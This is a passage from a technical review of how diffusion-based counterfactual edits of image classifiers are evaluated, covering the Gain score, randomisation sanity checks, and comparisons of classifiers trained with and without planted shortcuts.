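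Unbiasedness would detect an edit that mainly changed the background when the classifier mainly follows the square, but not the grey hair in the two-attribute model. In that model, an edit for the age-only classifier changes hair by at most 0.6 units for each unit of age, so age always changes more. With $\nu=1$ the edit scores 100%, just as it would if the hair had stayed the same. The score also doesn't count changes in any third attribute. On faces, the comparison also depends on how the oracle scales each attribute, because changes in blondness and apparent sex have no natural common unit.

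Bender, Kunz and colleagues point out two further weaknesses. An edit would pass the non-adversarial test if it contained a pattern that means nothing to people but fools every classifier trained on similar data. If the pattern also affected the oracle, the edit could score well on unbiasedness, sparsity and diversity. They suspect that this partly explains SCE's results on faces. SCE flipped the predictions of both the classifier and its copy for 96.5% of the CelebA-Blond photographs, but in a random sample it often did this by painting masks and textures on the faces.

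They also warn that the CelebA oracle favours their own method, DiDAE, on unbiasedness, sparsity and diversity. They trained the oracle on the same attribute labels that define DiDAE's editing directions, so its measurements line up with the changes DiDAE makes. They trained it on balanced groups, but found no independent model reliable enough to replace it.

### Gain

Bender, Kunz and colleagues put the most weight on a score called Gain, which measures whether the edits can help to repair a classifier. For each edit that flips the label, a teacher decides whether the true feature changed. The teacher is either a person or a classifier trained without the shortcut. If a face became male but kept its blond hair, the edit goes into the training data with its original label, "blond". If the hair changed colour, the teacher discards the edit. The classifier then trains further on the enlarged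 data, and

$$\text{Gain}=100\cdot\frac{A_{\text{after}}-A_{\text{before}}}{1-A_{\text{before}}}$$

where $A$ is the average accuracy across all combinations of class and shortcut in real test images. An improvement from 60% to 80% removes half the errors and gives a Gain of 50.

The researchers argue that a meaningless pattern cannot raise Gain, because the classifier learns nothing from it and the final measurement uses real photographs. On CelebA-Blond, DiDAE's Gain was 35.5 ± 2.3 and SCE's was 23.4 in its single run. On Square, SCE's Gain was higher, at 90.6 ± 1.0 compared with 77.0 ± 2.2 for DiDAE.

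An accompanying change can lower Gain if it affects the true feature. Suppose the classifier predicts blond hair only from sex, and the generator darkens the hair whenever it makes a face male. The teacher discards these edits, so the classifier learns nothing from them. But if the generator instead adds a beard that the classifier does not use, the classifier still learns from the edit that a male face can have blond hair. The beard may not affect Gain, so a high Gain does not show that everything in the edit came from the classifier.

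Gain can also be high when most edits are poor explanations. On Square, DiME flipped both the classifier and its copy for only 8.0% of photographs and had an average unbiasedness of 31.6%, yet its Gain was 69.1 ± 3.5. The researchers note that a few reasonable edits may be enough for a high Gain on simple data. In Zeid and Bender's test with blond hair and sex, DiME had a higher Gain than SCE (21.7 versus 15.0) despite a much lower NA (19.5% versus 98.9%).

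Unbiasedness and Gain also rank ACE and DiDAE differently. The third data set, Camelyon17, contains tissue images, and the hospital served as a shortcut for recognising tumours. On this data set, ACE had an unbiasedness of 93.9% and a Gain of 7.4 in a single run, while DiDAE averaged an unbiasedness of 56.8% and a Gain of 35.0 over four runs.

The same editing method can also receive very different Gains. In tests of DiDAE on CelebA-Blond with one random seed, Gain was 32.7 when the teacher judged every edit separately and 20.9 when a person judged whole groups of edits at once. It rose to 70.6 when the classifier being repaired was a linear one built on the image representation that DiDAE edits. Gains are also hard to compare across papers. DiME's Gain on Square was 9.3 in the 2025 benchmark of Bender, Herrmann and colleagues and 69.1 in the 2026 one, although both used the same type of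 classifier.

Computing Gain requires test images sorted by both class and shortcut. To use it on an ordinary classifier, someone must already know which attribute the classifier wrongly relies on.

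## What happens when the classifier is random or absent?

One way to test whether the classifier's training affects the edits is to replace the trained classifier with one that has learned nothing, or remove it, and run the editing method again. If the same changes appear, what the classifier learned was not needed to produce them. This test is more direct than the usual scores, which measure only the finished edits.

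### The randomisation test for heat maps

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced this check for saliency maps, heat maps of the parts of an image that supposedly influence a classifier's output. In one version, they replaced the network's trained weights with random ones and computed the map again. In the other, they trained the same kind of network on shuffled labels. The network memorised more than 95% of these labels but did no better than chance on new images. A map that looks the same after either change cannot show what the original network learned.

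Some popular methods failed. Guided Backpropagation produced almost the same maps no matter how much of the network the researchers randomised, while maps from plain gradients did change. The maps that barely changed looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a classifier.

Judging the maps by eye was unreliable. With two other methods, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of the network, although the positive and negative values no longer matched the original map. These methods in effect multiply the gradient by the image, so the image's outline can remain visible even when the gradient is random.

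Edited photographs have the same problem. An edit keeps most of the original, so edits made with a trained classifier and with a random one will look alike simply because they show the same person. The comparison therefore has to be between the changes rather than the finished pictures. The counterpart of the edge detector is the generator run without a classifier, which turns a photograph into a slightly different realistic photograph.

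Adebayo and colleagues write that their approach applies to any kind of explanation, but the choice between random weights and shuffled labels matters more for counterfactuals. Researchers can compute a heat map for any network, whereas a counterfactual has to change the network's prediction. An untrained network's output may hardly vary between pictures, which leaves few successful edits to compare. A network that has memorised shuffled labels gives confident and varied predictions, so they would probably be easier to flip.

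### Edits for an untrained AlexNet

Väth and colleagues tested a version of AlexNet, an older image classifier, with random weights and no training. They compared it with six trained classifiers, including an ordinary AlexNet, ConvNeXt and the robust network that DVCE uses as its helper. The diffusion model was trained on ImageNet without labels, and editing started halfway through the noising process.

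The study used 50 photographs from each of six classes and edited every photograph towards 11 target classes, which gave 3,300 edits. It repeated this in four settings, with and without the clean estimate and with and without the helper, for a total of 13,200 edits per classifier and 92,400 overall.

The main results cover only the most closely related pair for each of the six classes, such as cheetah to leopard, for a total of 300 edits per setting. The trained classifiers also served as oracles for one another's edits. The table shows the results with the clean estimate. The oracle column gives the lowest and highest shares of edits that individual oracles assigned to the target class.

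| Classifier under study | Helper used | Flip rate | Target class according to oracles | Perceptual distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained AlexNet | Yes | 0% | 14–23% | 0.26 |
| Untrained AlexNet | No | 0% | 0–4% | 0.22 |
| Trained AlexNet | Yes | 99% | 32–43% | 0.32 |
| Trained AlexNet | No | 98% | 3–10% | 0.28 |
| ConvNeXt | Yes | 95% | 28–54% | 0.29 |
| ConvNeXt | No | 83% | 1–20% | 0.25 |
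| Robust network (the helper itself) | No effect | 84% | 66–76% | 0.38 |

The researchers had expected no meaningful changes with the untrained network. The network assigned none of the edited images to the target class. The oracles assigned 14% to 23% of them to that class, even though the network's gradient contains no information about what a leopard looks like.

The information about the target class came from the helper, not from the generator's prior alone. DVCE's cone projection mixes part of the helper's gradient into the guidance, and without this projection the share fell to between 0% and 4%. Removing the clean estimate instead changed the share by at most three percentage points. The generator drew the leopard-like features because the helper's gradient pushed the image towards them.

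The size of the effect is plausible. An untrained network's gradient is probably almost perpendicular to the robust helper network's, in which case cone projection gives the helper's direction a weight of 0.5. When the helper guided the edits alone, the other classifiers assigned 66% to 76% of them to the target class. Guidance at half that strength, mixed with a meaningless gradient, gave 14% to 23%.

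For less closely related pairs, such as cheetah to pizza, the share was only about 5% to 8%. Even this may be too high, because the target list included two of the original classes. When the method edits a photograph of a burrito towards burrito, an oracle can classify the image as the target even if nothing has changed.

The flip rate of zero doesn't show whether editing changed the untrained network's output. The network classified images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and its accuracy on real photographs was 0%. It assigned 99% of the edits to neither the original nor the target class, but it had presumably mislabelled the original photographs too, so that figure doesn't show whether its output changed either.

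The trained AlexNet is the closest comparison because it differs from the untrained one only in its weights. With the helper, the oracles assigned 14–23% of the untrained network's edits to the target class and 32–43% of the trained network's, so the edits clearly depended on what the classifier had learned. But SimCLR, a network that learned most of its features without labels, had a lower share than the untrained AlexNet with every oracle, even though it classifies 74% of ImageNet photographs correctly. With the helper, the oracles assigned only 7–20% of its edits to the target class. The share of edits that the oracles assign to the target class is therefore not enough to tell whether the classifier behind the edits had learned anything.

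### How much of the change has nothing to do with the classifier?

The edits for the untrained network were almost as far from the original photographs as those for ConvNeXt, with a perceptual distance of 0.26 compared with 0.29. Much of the change in such an edit may therefore be unrelated to anything a classifier has learned.

Väth and colleagues attribute the changes in the untrained network's edits to cone projection. This explanation is convincing for the features of the target class, but not for the changes as a whole, because a distance of 0.22 remained without the helper. The high noise level probably caused this remaining distance, since starting halfway through the noising process destroys much of the photograph's detail and the generator has to replace it. The random gradient may also have contributed. A run without any guidance would have separated the two effects, but the study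 did not include one.

It is tempting to divide 0.26 by 0.29 and conclude that 90% of ConvNeXt's edit has nothing to do with ConvNeXt. But distances do not add up like this. The study also measured the ordinary straight-line distance between pixel values, where the geometry is familiar. On this measure the untrained network's edits were 0.59 units from the originals and ConvNeXt's were 0.62. Subtracting gives a classifier share of 0.03. But if the classifier's contribution is perpendicular to the unrelated change, the two combine like the sides of a right triangle, and the contribution is

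$$\sqrt{0.62^2-0.59^2}\approx 0.19$$

This is six times as large. If the two partly cancel, the contribution is larger still. The two distances show only that the contribution is between 0.03 and 1.21 units, and even this assumes that the unrelated change is the same for both classifiers.

Measuring the distance between the two edits would be more useful than comparing how far each is from the original, because two edits can be equally far from the original and still change different things. If both edits start from the same photograph and use the same random noise, any difference between them must come from the guidance.

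The strength of the guidance also matters for such a comparison. DVCE rescales the classifier's gradient to a length that does not depend on the gradient itself, so an untrained network guides the image as strongly as a trained one, but in a meaningless direction. Without rescaling, the untrained network's gradient might be so small that the test would amount to running the generator alone.

### DiME without guidance

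Jeanneret and colleagues tested DiME without any guidance from the classifier. They added noise to photographs of faces up to the usual step 60, then let the diffusion model remove it. This flipped the classifier's label in 8.6% of cases, compared with 97.9% for the full method, so the classifier's gradient was responsible for nearly all of DiME's successes on this small validation sample.

In the 8.6% of faces that flipped without guidance, the generator made every change. In the two-attribute model, an unguided reconstruction moves a face towards the average, which could carry it across a nearby decision boundary. If the same photographs also flip with guidance, roughly one in eleven of DiME's successful edits would have flipped without it. Someone who saw only the finished edit might credit the classifier with changes that the generator made by itself.

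The full method changed the photographs slightly less than the generator did alone. The table shows the average pixel change and the average probability of the target class, both for successful edits only. In the middle row, guidance stops as soon as the clean estimate flips the label, and the generator finishes the picture without it.

| Guidance | Flip rate | Pixel change | Probability of target class |
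|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 0.0492 | 0.74 |
| Until the label flips | 97.3% | 0.0467 | 0.65 |
| Throughout | 97.9% | 0.0430 | 0.92 |

The unguided run is a baseline for the flip rate, but subtracting its pixel change from the total doesn't measure the classifier's share. The result would be negative, because DiME's closeness terms undo some of the generator's changes while the classifier's gradient adds others.

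When Jeanneret and colleagues computed the classifier's gradient directly on the noisy image, the flip rate was 19.7%, only 11 percentage points higher than with no guidance. Even a trained classifier can therefore have little effect on the edit if the method runs it on images too noisy for it to classify.

In *GradCheck*, Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on clean pictures of four kinds of sports ball. It was right 99.2% of the time on clean pictures but only 26.7% on noisy ones, where guessing would give 25%. They used it to guide a diffusion model that started from pure noise. The guidance direction at each denoising step was almost perpendicular to the previous one, as it would be for random vectors, and they inferred that the classifier's gradients were almost random for most of the process. The classifier itself assigned only 16% of the finished pictures to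 the requested class, compared with 97% when a classifier trained on noisy pictures guided the model.

The clean estimate raised the first figure to 39%, and adding a technique that smooths the gradient over successive steps raised it to 86%. The problem also occurs with faces. In *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025) found that a classifier trained on clean faces to recognise women was only guessing before a quarter of the noising steps had been applied.

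A randomisation test would expose a method whose guidance is mostly close to random, because replacing the trained classifier with a random one would hardly change the edits.

### What a method can hide while passing the test

If the edits change when the classifier is randomised, the method responds to the classifier, but some of the changes in the original edit may still come from the diffusion model.

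The two-attribute model makes this easy to see. At full noise, the edit is proportional to $Sw$, which for the age-only classifier is $(1,0.6)$. Suppose that randomising the classifier happens to give the weights $(-0.5,0.9)$. The edit is then proportional to

$$S\begin{pmatrix}-0.5\\0.9\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.04\\0.60\end{pmatrix}$$

This edit changes almost nothing but hair, so it is very different from the first one, and the method passes. But the grey hair in the first edit still came from the generator, because the age-only classifier gives hair no weight.

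Bender, Kunz and colleagues define a faithful counterfactual more strictly. The change should be perpendicular to the classifier's decision boundary, which for a linear classifier means along $w$. They measure this by the cosine of the angle between the change and the perpendicular, which should be close to 1 or −1. For the age-only classifier, the edit $(1,0.6)$ has a cosine of 0.86. An edit that ignored the classifier would typically have a cosine close to 0 in the many dimensions of a real image. Randomisation can distinguish 0.86 from 0 but not from 1, and the grey hair causes the gap between 0.86 and 1. The researchers add that nobody can check this condition directly on real images, so they use substitutes such as the non-adversarial rate.

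Random classifiers are also poorly suited to revealing what the generator adds alongside the changes a classifier drives. The generator adds grey hair when something else makes a face look older, but a random classifier's gradient doesn't point towards wrinkles, so it usually doesn't age the face and trigger this addition. The low oracle shares in the untrained network's edits without the helper therefore show that the generator does not drift towards a requested class by itself, but not what it adds once a trained classifier pushes the image towards that class. The oracle shares also counted only the target class, so a change to the background, for example, would not have affected them unless it also changed an oracle's label.

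In the two-attribute model, many random classifiers could reveal the generator's correlation. If their weights point in all directions equally often, the changes in age and hair have a covariance proportional to $C^2$, where $C$ is the posterior covariance. The correlation between the two changes across edits is then 0.88 at full noise and 0.65 at $k=1$, although the weights are uncorrelated. This would be hard to observe in real images. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, so a random direction typically has a component of only about 0.002 along any particular direction, such as ageing. This figure is rough because an untrained network's gradient is not completely random. Adebayo and colleagues showed that even a single layer with random weights can produce a gradient that traces the edges in an image.

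Subtracting an unguided run has a similar limit. If both runs use the same noise, the difference between them excludes changes the generator would have made without guidance. In the two-attribute model, this difference is $sCw$. For the age-only classifier at $k=1$, it still includes 0.37 units of grey hair per unit of age.

### Discarding edits that do not flip the label

To address their results with the untrained network, Väth and colleagues propose discarding every edit that the classifier under study does not assign to the target class. This would have removed all of the untrained network's edits, including those the oracles classified as leopards. This rule is a sensible minimum, and DiME already counts such edits as failures.

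The remedy does not address the edits that pass the filter. In the paper's own results for the trained AlexNet, adding the helper raised the flip rate only from 98% to 99%, so the filter would have kept almost every edit in both settings. But the oracles assigned 3% to 10% of the edits to the target class without the helper and 32% to 43% with it. The helper thus had a large effect on what the edits showed. A viewer would naturally take the features it added as the reason for the flip, even though the classifier flipped almost as often without the helper.

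Accompanying changes from the generator pass in the same way, as do edits that fail to flip the prediction of a copy of the classifier. Most of DiME's edits failed to do so in the copyright-tag test by Bender, Herrmann and colleagues.

The filter may fail even with a random classifier if there are only two classes. Väth's untrained network had 1,000 possible classes and never predicted the right one. An untrained network that classifies faces as "young" or "old" must output one of the two, and a small edit might be enough to change that output. The edit would then count as a success although the network had learned nothing about age.

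### Problems with the randomisation test itself

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the randomisation test can also mislead when it is used to judge heat maps. When they blurred the regions that each map marked as most important, the maps from Guided Backpropagation predicted the effect on the classifier's output better than plain gradients did, even though Guided Backpropagation does badly on the randomisation test and plain gradients do well.

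One reason is that noise scores well. A common measure of similarity between two maps $A$ and $B$ contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+c}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+c}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $c$ is a small constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, so the measure rates them as very different. A method that produced nothing but noise would pass easily, because its map would change every time.

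Diffusion edits are random by design. When Jeanneret and colleagues ran DiME five times on the same photographs with the same classifier, the average perceptual distance between the results was 0.213. If researchers compared one edit for a trained classifier with one for a random classifier, the two would differ considerably even if the classifier had no effect. Researchers need to use the same noise in both runs, or show that edits differ more between the two classifiers than between repeated runs with one classifier.

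The other reason is that randomisation often leaves part of the network's behaviour intact. Adebayo and colleagues randomised networks from the output layer downwards, so the early layers kept their trained weights until the end. If these layers do not respond to a patch of grass, later layers cannot respond to it either, and an accurate map should leave the grass blank both before and after the later layers are randomised. Strongly active units also tend to remain influential. Under random weights, if one group of units is ten times as active as another group of the same size, the less active group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a positive output.

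Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, and its outputs still correlated strongly with the original ones, so a faithful explanation should also stay similar. This objection does not apply to the AlexNet experiment, because AlexNet has no skip connections and all its weights were random. It would apply if someone randomised only the last layers of a modern face classifier and expected completely different edits.

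Binder and colleagues conclude that randomising a model can show whether an explanation depends on it, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass this test. They note that a randomised network is unlike any classifier people would use, so it is unclear which practical property is measured by the size of the change in the explanation. For the same reason, an editing method whose output changes more under randomisation does not necessarily explain a trained classifier better.

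The choice of images can also affect the result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) tested heat maps on images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed on these images. The equivalent test for edits would use photographs that could plausibly change in several ways. If the generator can realistically alter a photograph in only one way, the edits for a trained and a random classifier may look similar even if the method follows the classifier closely.

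The test can still serve as a first check. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to reporting heat maps and similar explanations, still treats both of Adebayo and colleagues' tests as necessary, though not sufficient. Yet a limited search found no test of diffusion edits with a random classifier after the one by Väth and colleagues. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues cite both Adebayo's and Binder's papers and compare four editing methods, but use only trained classifiers. The search also found no test with a classifier trained on shuffled labels, which would let researchers compare successful edits.

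## What do edits for differently trained classifiers show?

Edits for an untrained classifier are rarely worth comparing, because it seldom assigns the edited images to the target class. Researchers can instead compare two trained classifiers, for example one trained on photographs in which only men smile and another trained on photographs without that link. They edit the same photographs for both, with the same generator, settings and random noise. If adding a smile turns women into men only for the first classifier, that classifier's training caused the change. If it happens for both, the generator is the more likely cause.

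### Smiles and sex

This kind of test is older than diffusion counterfactuals. Joshi and colleagues developed it in 2018 for a method called xGEM, and Singla and colleagues adapted it in 2020 for Progressive Exaggeration, which uses a generative adversarial network. Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues repeated the test with DiVE in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (2021). DiVE's generator is a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and then decodes it. DiVE changes the code until the classifier's label flips.

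The experiment used two smile classifiers. The biased one was trained on a version of CelebA in which men smile and women do not, and the unbiased one on a version without this link. An oracle judged the person's sex in every edit that flipped the label. The comparison also included xGEM+, a version of xGEM rebuilt with DiVE's network architecture. The table shows how often the edits changed the person's sex.

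| Method | Target | Biased classifier | Unbiased classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive Exaggeration | Smiling | 12% | 7% |
| Progressive Exaggeration | Not smiling | 35% | 8% |
| xGEM+ | Smiling | 29% | 13% |
| xGEM+ | Not smiling | 33% | 15% |
| DiVE | Smiling | 22% | 10% |
| DiVE | Not smiling | 36% | 7% |

Every method changed the person's sex more often for the biased classifier. The last column shows how often sex changed when explaining the classifier's decision gave little reason to change it. All three methods explained the same unbiased classifier, so the range from 7% to 15% must come from the methods and their generators, or from the oracle's mistakes on the edited faces.

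The sex of the edited faces would have been a poor guide to how often the edits changed sex. The oracle classified 89% of DiVE's edits towards smiling as male, but only 22% had changed sex, so at least 67% of these faces were male before editing.

The change rates do not measure how strongly the biased classifier relies on sex. Singla and colleagues considered a method better if it changed sex more often for the biased classifier and less often for the unbiased one. Rodríguez and colleagues objected that a classifier trained on data where sex and smiling are linked may rely on that link only partly, so a very high rate would overstate the bias. They therefore compared the rates with the gap between the classifier's accuracy on men and on women. For the biased classifier, this gap was 75 percentage points for smiling and 67 for not smiling, far above any of the change rates.

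But it is unclear whether the two quantities should match. A classifier that uses both the mouth and the person's sex can have a large gap in accuracy even if changing the mouth alone can flip its label. DiVE's 22% could then accurately describe edits that mostly changed only the mouth because that was easier.

### What the generator learned from

Progressive Exaggeration trains its generator on the same data as the classifier. Replacing the biased classifier with the unbiased one therefore means replacing the generator too, so either network could have caused the difference in the edits.

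In the two-attribute model, if the age-only classifier stays the same while the generator's correlation between age and grey hair rises from 0 to 0.6, the edit changes from $(1,0)$ to a multiple of $(1,0.6)$. Someone who thought that only the classifier had changed would wrongly conclude that it had started to use grey hair.

Using the same generator for both classifiers causes the opposite error if that generator learned the planted link. With a correlation of 0.95, the edit for the age-only classifier changes hair by 0.95 units per unit of age, compared with 1 unit for a classifier that weighs age and hair equally. A viewer would hardly see a difference between the edits, even though the classifiers are very different, and at a correlation of exactly 1 there would be no difference to see.

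DiVE avoids both errors because its autoencoder was not trained on the biased photographs. The planted link also ran against the expectation, mentioned by Rodríguez and colleagues, that women smile in photographs. If the autoencoder had learned a link between smiling and sex from ordinary CelebA photographs, it would probably have made smiling faces more feminine. The extra changes of sex for the biased classifier are therefore good evidence that this classifier had learned the planted link.

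Another of their experiments separated the generator's data from the classifier's more thoroughly. They used small black-and-white images of letters and gave each letter its own set of fonts, so that a classifier could identify a letter by its font. The autoencoder learned from 32 characters, and DiVE made edits for 16 others. It still found edits that changed the classifier's label while an oracle recognised the original letter. This experiment compared editing methods rather than classifiers, so it does not show how often such edits would appear for a classifier trained without the link between letters and fonts.

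### The same edits shown to three classifiers

*Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* tests planted shortcuts with diffusion models, but it keeps the edits the same and changes only the classifier used to evaluate them.

On CelebA, the task was to predict age and the shortcut was a smile. A separate smile classifier guided FastDiME, which added smiles to unsmiling faces and removed them from smiling ones. The researchers then ran three age classifiers on the original and edited photographs. The classifiers were trained on data in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the photographs in one age class showed a smile. At 50%, smiling and age were not linked. The researchers did the same for chest X-rays, where the task was to recognise an enlarged heart and the shortcut was a pacemaker.

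The table shows the average change in the classifiers' outputs, which are probabilities between 0 and 1. A negative number means a change in the opposite direction.

| Shortcut | Share with shortcut in training | Change, ignoring direction | Fall when removed | Rise when added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker | 100% | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Pacemaker | 75% | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Pacemaker | 50% | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
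| Smile | 100% | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Smile | 75% | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Smile | 50% | 0.14 | 0.09 | −0.04 |

The edits changed the classifier's output more when the link in training was stronger. The same was true for chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs and for ruler marks beside skin lesions.

Tests on real images confirm that the classifiers trained with a strong link relied on something connected with the shortcut. The researchers measured how often each classifier ranked an image with the condition above one without it, where guessing gives 0.5. The heart classifier trained on fully linked data scored 0.98 on X-rays with the planted link and 0.58 on balanced X-rays. The classifier trained without the link scored about the same on both (0.72 and 0.73). The researchers point out that such a drop cannot identify the feature responsible. If X-rays with pacemakers also tended to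 contain a printed text marker, the classifier might have used the marker instead. An edit that removes only the pacemaker can separate its effect from the marker's.

Whether the edits removed only the pacemaker depends on the generator. The CelebA generator came from DiME and learned from ordinary CelebA photographs, not the linked subsets. The paper does not state which X-rays the medical generators learned from. Pacemakers and heart disease are correlated even in ordinary hospital data, so a generator could have learned to shrink the heart when it removes a pacemaker. The researchers acknowledge this risk. They trained the pacemaker classifier only on patients with the disease, so it could not use the disease to recognise pacemakers, and they restricted the edits to small regions.

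The classifier trained without the link was supposed to learn heart size, so its output should have fallen when FastDiME removed pacemakers if the edits had regularly shrunk the heart. On average, its output hardly changed. In individual X-rays it changed by 0.12, but in both directions, so whatever else the edits altered had no consistent effect. However, this classifier scored a mediocre 0.73 on balanced X-rays, so it could have missed a slight change in the heart.

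The smile results are less clear. For the classifier trained without a link, the output fell both when FastDiME removed a smile (by 0.09) and when it added one (by 0.04). If the classifier relied on smiles, its output should move in opposite directions for the two edits. Both drops more likely come from something the edits did to all the faces, such as smoothing the skin.

If adding and removing a smile have equal and opposite effects, the smile's effect is the average of the fall and the rise in each row, and the shared fall is half their difference. The smile's effect is then about 0.32, 0.11 and 0.03 for the three classifiers, in the order of the table, while the shared fall is between 0.05 and 0.07 for all of them. Training therefore greatly changed how the classifiers respond to smiles but changed very little how they respond to the rest of the edit.

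This experiment is good evidence about what the age and heart classifiers rely on. But neither classifier guided any of the edits, so the experiment does not show what a counterfactual made for either one would look like.

### Blond hair and hospitals

In the benchmarks of Bender, Zeid and colleagues, the classifier with the planted shortcut does guide the edits. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues trained a classifier on tissue images from Camelyon17 in which all malignant samples came from one hospital and all benign ones from another. The dominant rate, an earlier version of their unbiasedness measure, was 64.8% for SCE and 64.5% for FastDiME, but 12.8% for ACE and 2.1% for DiME. Someone using only DiME would probably have missed this classifier's main feature.

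They do not report whether the generator learned from images with the planted link. This matters a lot when the link is perfect, because a generator that has seen malignant tissue from only one hospital will tend to add that hospital's staining whenever it makes tissue look malignant. The edits would then change the staining even for a classifier that ignored it.

Zeid and Bender avoid this problem by using pretrained generators, Stable Diffusion 3 for faces and PathLDM for tissue images, without retraining either on the linked data. On Camelyon17, their method repaired the classifier much better than the next best method, SCE, with a Gain of 47.9 compared with 22.2. They attribute this to their generators' broader training data, in contrast to "potentially biased task-specific generators".

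The explanation is plausible, but the methods also differ in how they guide and restrict the edits. On faces, where the planted link was between blond hair and being female, Zeid and Bender's method had a Gain of 21.6, no better than DiME's.

For the face classifier, the example edits are more informative than the scores. When Zeid and Bender's method edited dark-haired men towards "blond", the faces became more feminine but the hair stayed dark. Stable Diffusion 3 was not trained on the planted link, though it may well have learned an ordinary association between blond hair and women. If that association had caused the edit, the hair should have become lighter too.

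The flipped label is also stronger evidence here than in most edits. The hair did not change colour, so something else must have changed the classifier's output. It could have been any of the feminine features or a pattern too faint to see, but the edit rules out a classifier that uses only hair colour.

The same reasoning applies to a classifier without a planted shortcut, which Bender, Herrmann and colleagues trained on ordinary CelebA photographs to recognise blond hair. SCE produced some edits that changed the hair colour and others that altered masculine or feminine features. The researchers conclude that the classifier had learned a shortcut. They are probably right in the cases where the label flipped even though the hair stayed blond.

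Another of Zeid and Bender's examples lacks this support. High-resolution edits of blond hair also changed eye colour, and the researchers conclude that their method had identified blue eyes as a feature linked to the classifier's decision. But blue eyes and blond hair also occur together in the photographs that a general image generator learns from. If the hair changed in the same edit, the change in the classifier's decision does not show whether the eyes contributed. One test would be to train a second classifier on photographs in which eye and hair colour are unrelated. If edits for that classifier changed the eyes just as often, the generator would be the likely source.

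Zeid and Bender trained blond-hair classifiers with and without the planted link, but they do not report how often the edits changed a person's sex for each classifier. They do report the diversity of the edits, which was 62.4% for the ordinary classifier and 35.8% for the one with the planted link, although Stable Diffusion 3 made the edits for both. They suggest that a classifier with a strong shortcut relies on only a few features, which leaves fewer ways to flip its label. Unless the two sets of test photographs were very different, the drop in diversity shows that the edits depended on the classifier, but not which attributes the classifier used.

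### How the prior blurs the difference

A classifier trained on data with a planted link between a feature and the label usually relies on that feature as well as the intended one. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) added a watermark to CelebA photographs and made it bolder on most of the smiling faces. Heat maps for a smile classifier trained on these photographs highlighted both the mouth and the watermark. In one photograph of an unsmiling person, the mouth counted towards "not smiling" and the bold watermark counted against it.

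The two-attribute model can represent such a pair of classifiers. The age-only classifier has weights $(1,0)$. A mixed classifier, which learned from photographs with a link between age and grey hair, has weights $(1,0.6)$. They weigh age equally and differ only in hair. The generator is the same for both and has learned a correlation of 0.6. At full noise, the edits are proportional to

$$S\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0.6\end{pmatrix},\qquad S\begin{pmatrix}1\\0.6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.36\\1.2\end{pmatrix}$$

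The edits differ, so the comparison correctly shows that the classifier matters. But the difference, $(0.36,0.6)$, wrongly suggests that the mixed classifier weighs age more heavily. The extra 0.36 units of age appear because the mixed classifier pushes towards grey hair, and people with grey hair are older on average in the prior.

This calculation gives both edits the same guidance strength. Many methods instead stop once the label has flipped, which can lead to a different wrong conclusion. Suppose each classifier's score has to rise by 1 to flip the label. The edit for the age-only classifier is still $(1,0.6)$, but the edit for the mixed classifier is only about $(0.65,0.58)$, because its score rises with both attributes. Hair changes by almost the same amount in both edits, although only the mixed classifier uses it, so a viewer would conclude that the classifiers differ in how they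 use age.

Comparing the hair change per unit of age avoids dependence on edit size. The table gives this ratio for several noise levels, where $k$ is again the signal-to-noise ratio.

| Ratio $k$ | Age-only classifier | Mixed classifier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full noise) | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| 9 | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.57 |

The mixed classifier always has the higher ratio, so the comparison is correct about the direction of the difference. But at full noise, the ratios differ by less than half of the true difference in weights, 0.6. The difference in ratios gets closer to 0.6 as the noise decreases, but faint adversarial patterns then become a problem.

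Testing both classifiers on the same edit, as in the FastDiME experiment, works better in this model. An edit guided by a hair classifier is proportional to $(0.6,1)$ at full noise, so it also makes the face look older. It raises the age-only classifier's score by 0.6, which alone would wrongly suggest that this classifier uses hair. The mixed classifier's score rises by 1.2. The added age raises both scores equally, so the remaining difference of 0.6 equals the difference in hair weights.

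This comparison works only if the classifiers weigh age equally. A classifier trained on data where the shortcut is perfectly linked to age may rely on the shortcut and make little use of age. The accompanying change in age would then affect its score less than the age-only classifier's, so the difference between the scores would understate its reliance on the shortcut.

### Images on which two classifiers disagree

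Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, use a diffusion model to search directly for differences between classifiers. Instead of making an edit for each classifier and comparing the results, they look for a single image $x$ that one classifier assigns to class $y$ and the other does not. They maximise

$$p_f(y\mid x)-p_g(y\mid x)$$

where $p_f$ and $p_g$ are the probabilities that the two classifiers give to the class. The image comes from Stable Diffusion, starting from random noise and the prompt "a photograph of a" followed by the class name. The method then adjusts the noise and the numbers that represent the prompt, passing the gradient back through all the denoising steps. No input photograph is involved, so the result is a new image and not an edit.

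One pair consisted of two networks of the same type, only one of which was trained to resist adversarial changes. Images that only the resistant network recognised kept the object's shape but had smooth, cartoon-like surfaces. Images that only the other network recognised had richer textures and altered shapes. This agrees with earlier findings that resistant networks rely more on shape. The same generator produced both sets of images and neither network had a planted link, so the contrast is good evidence that the smooth surfaces reflect a difference between the networks.

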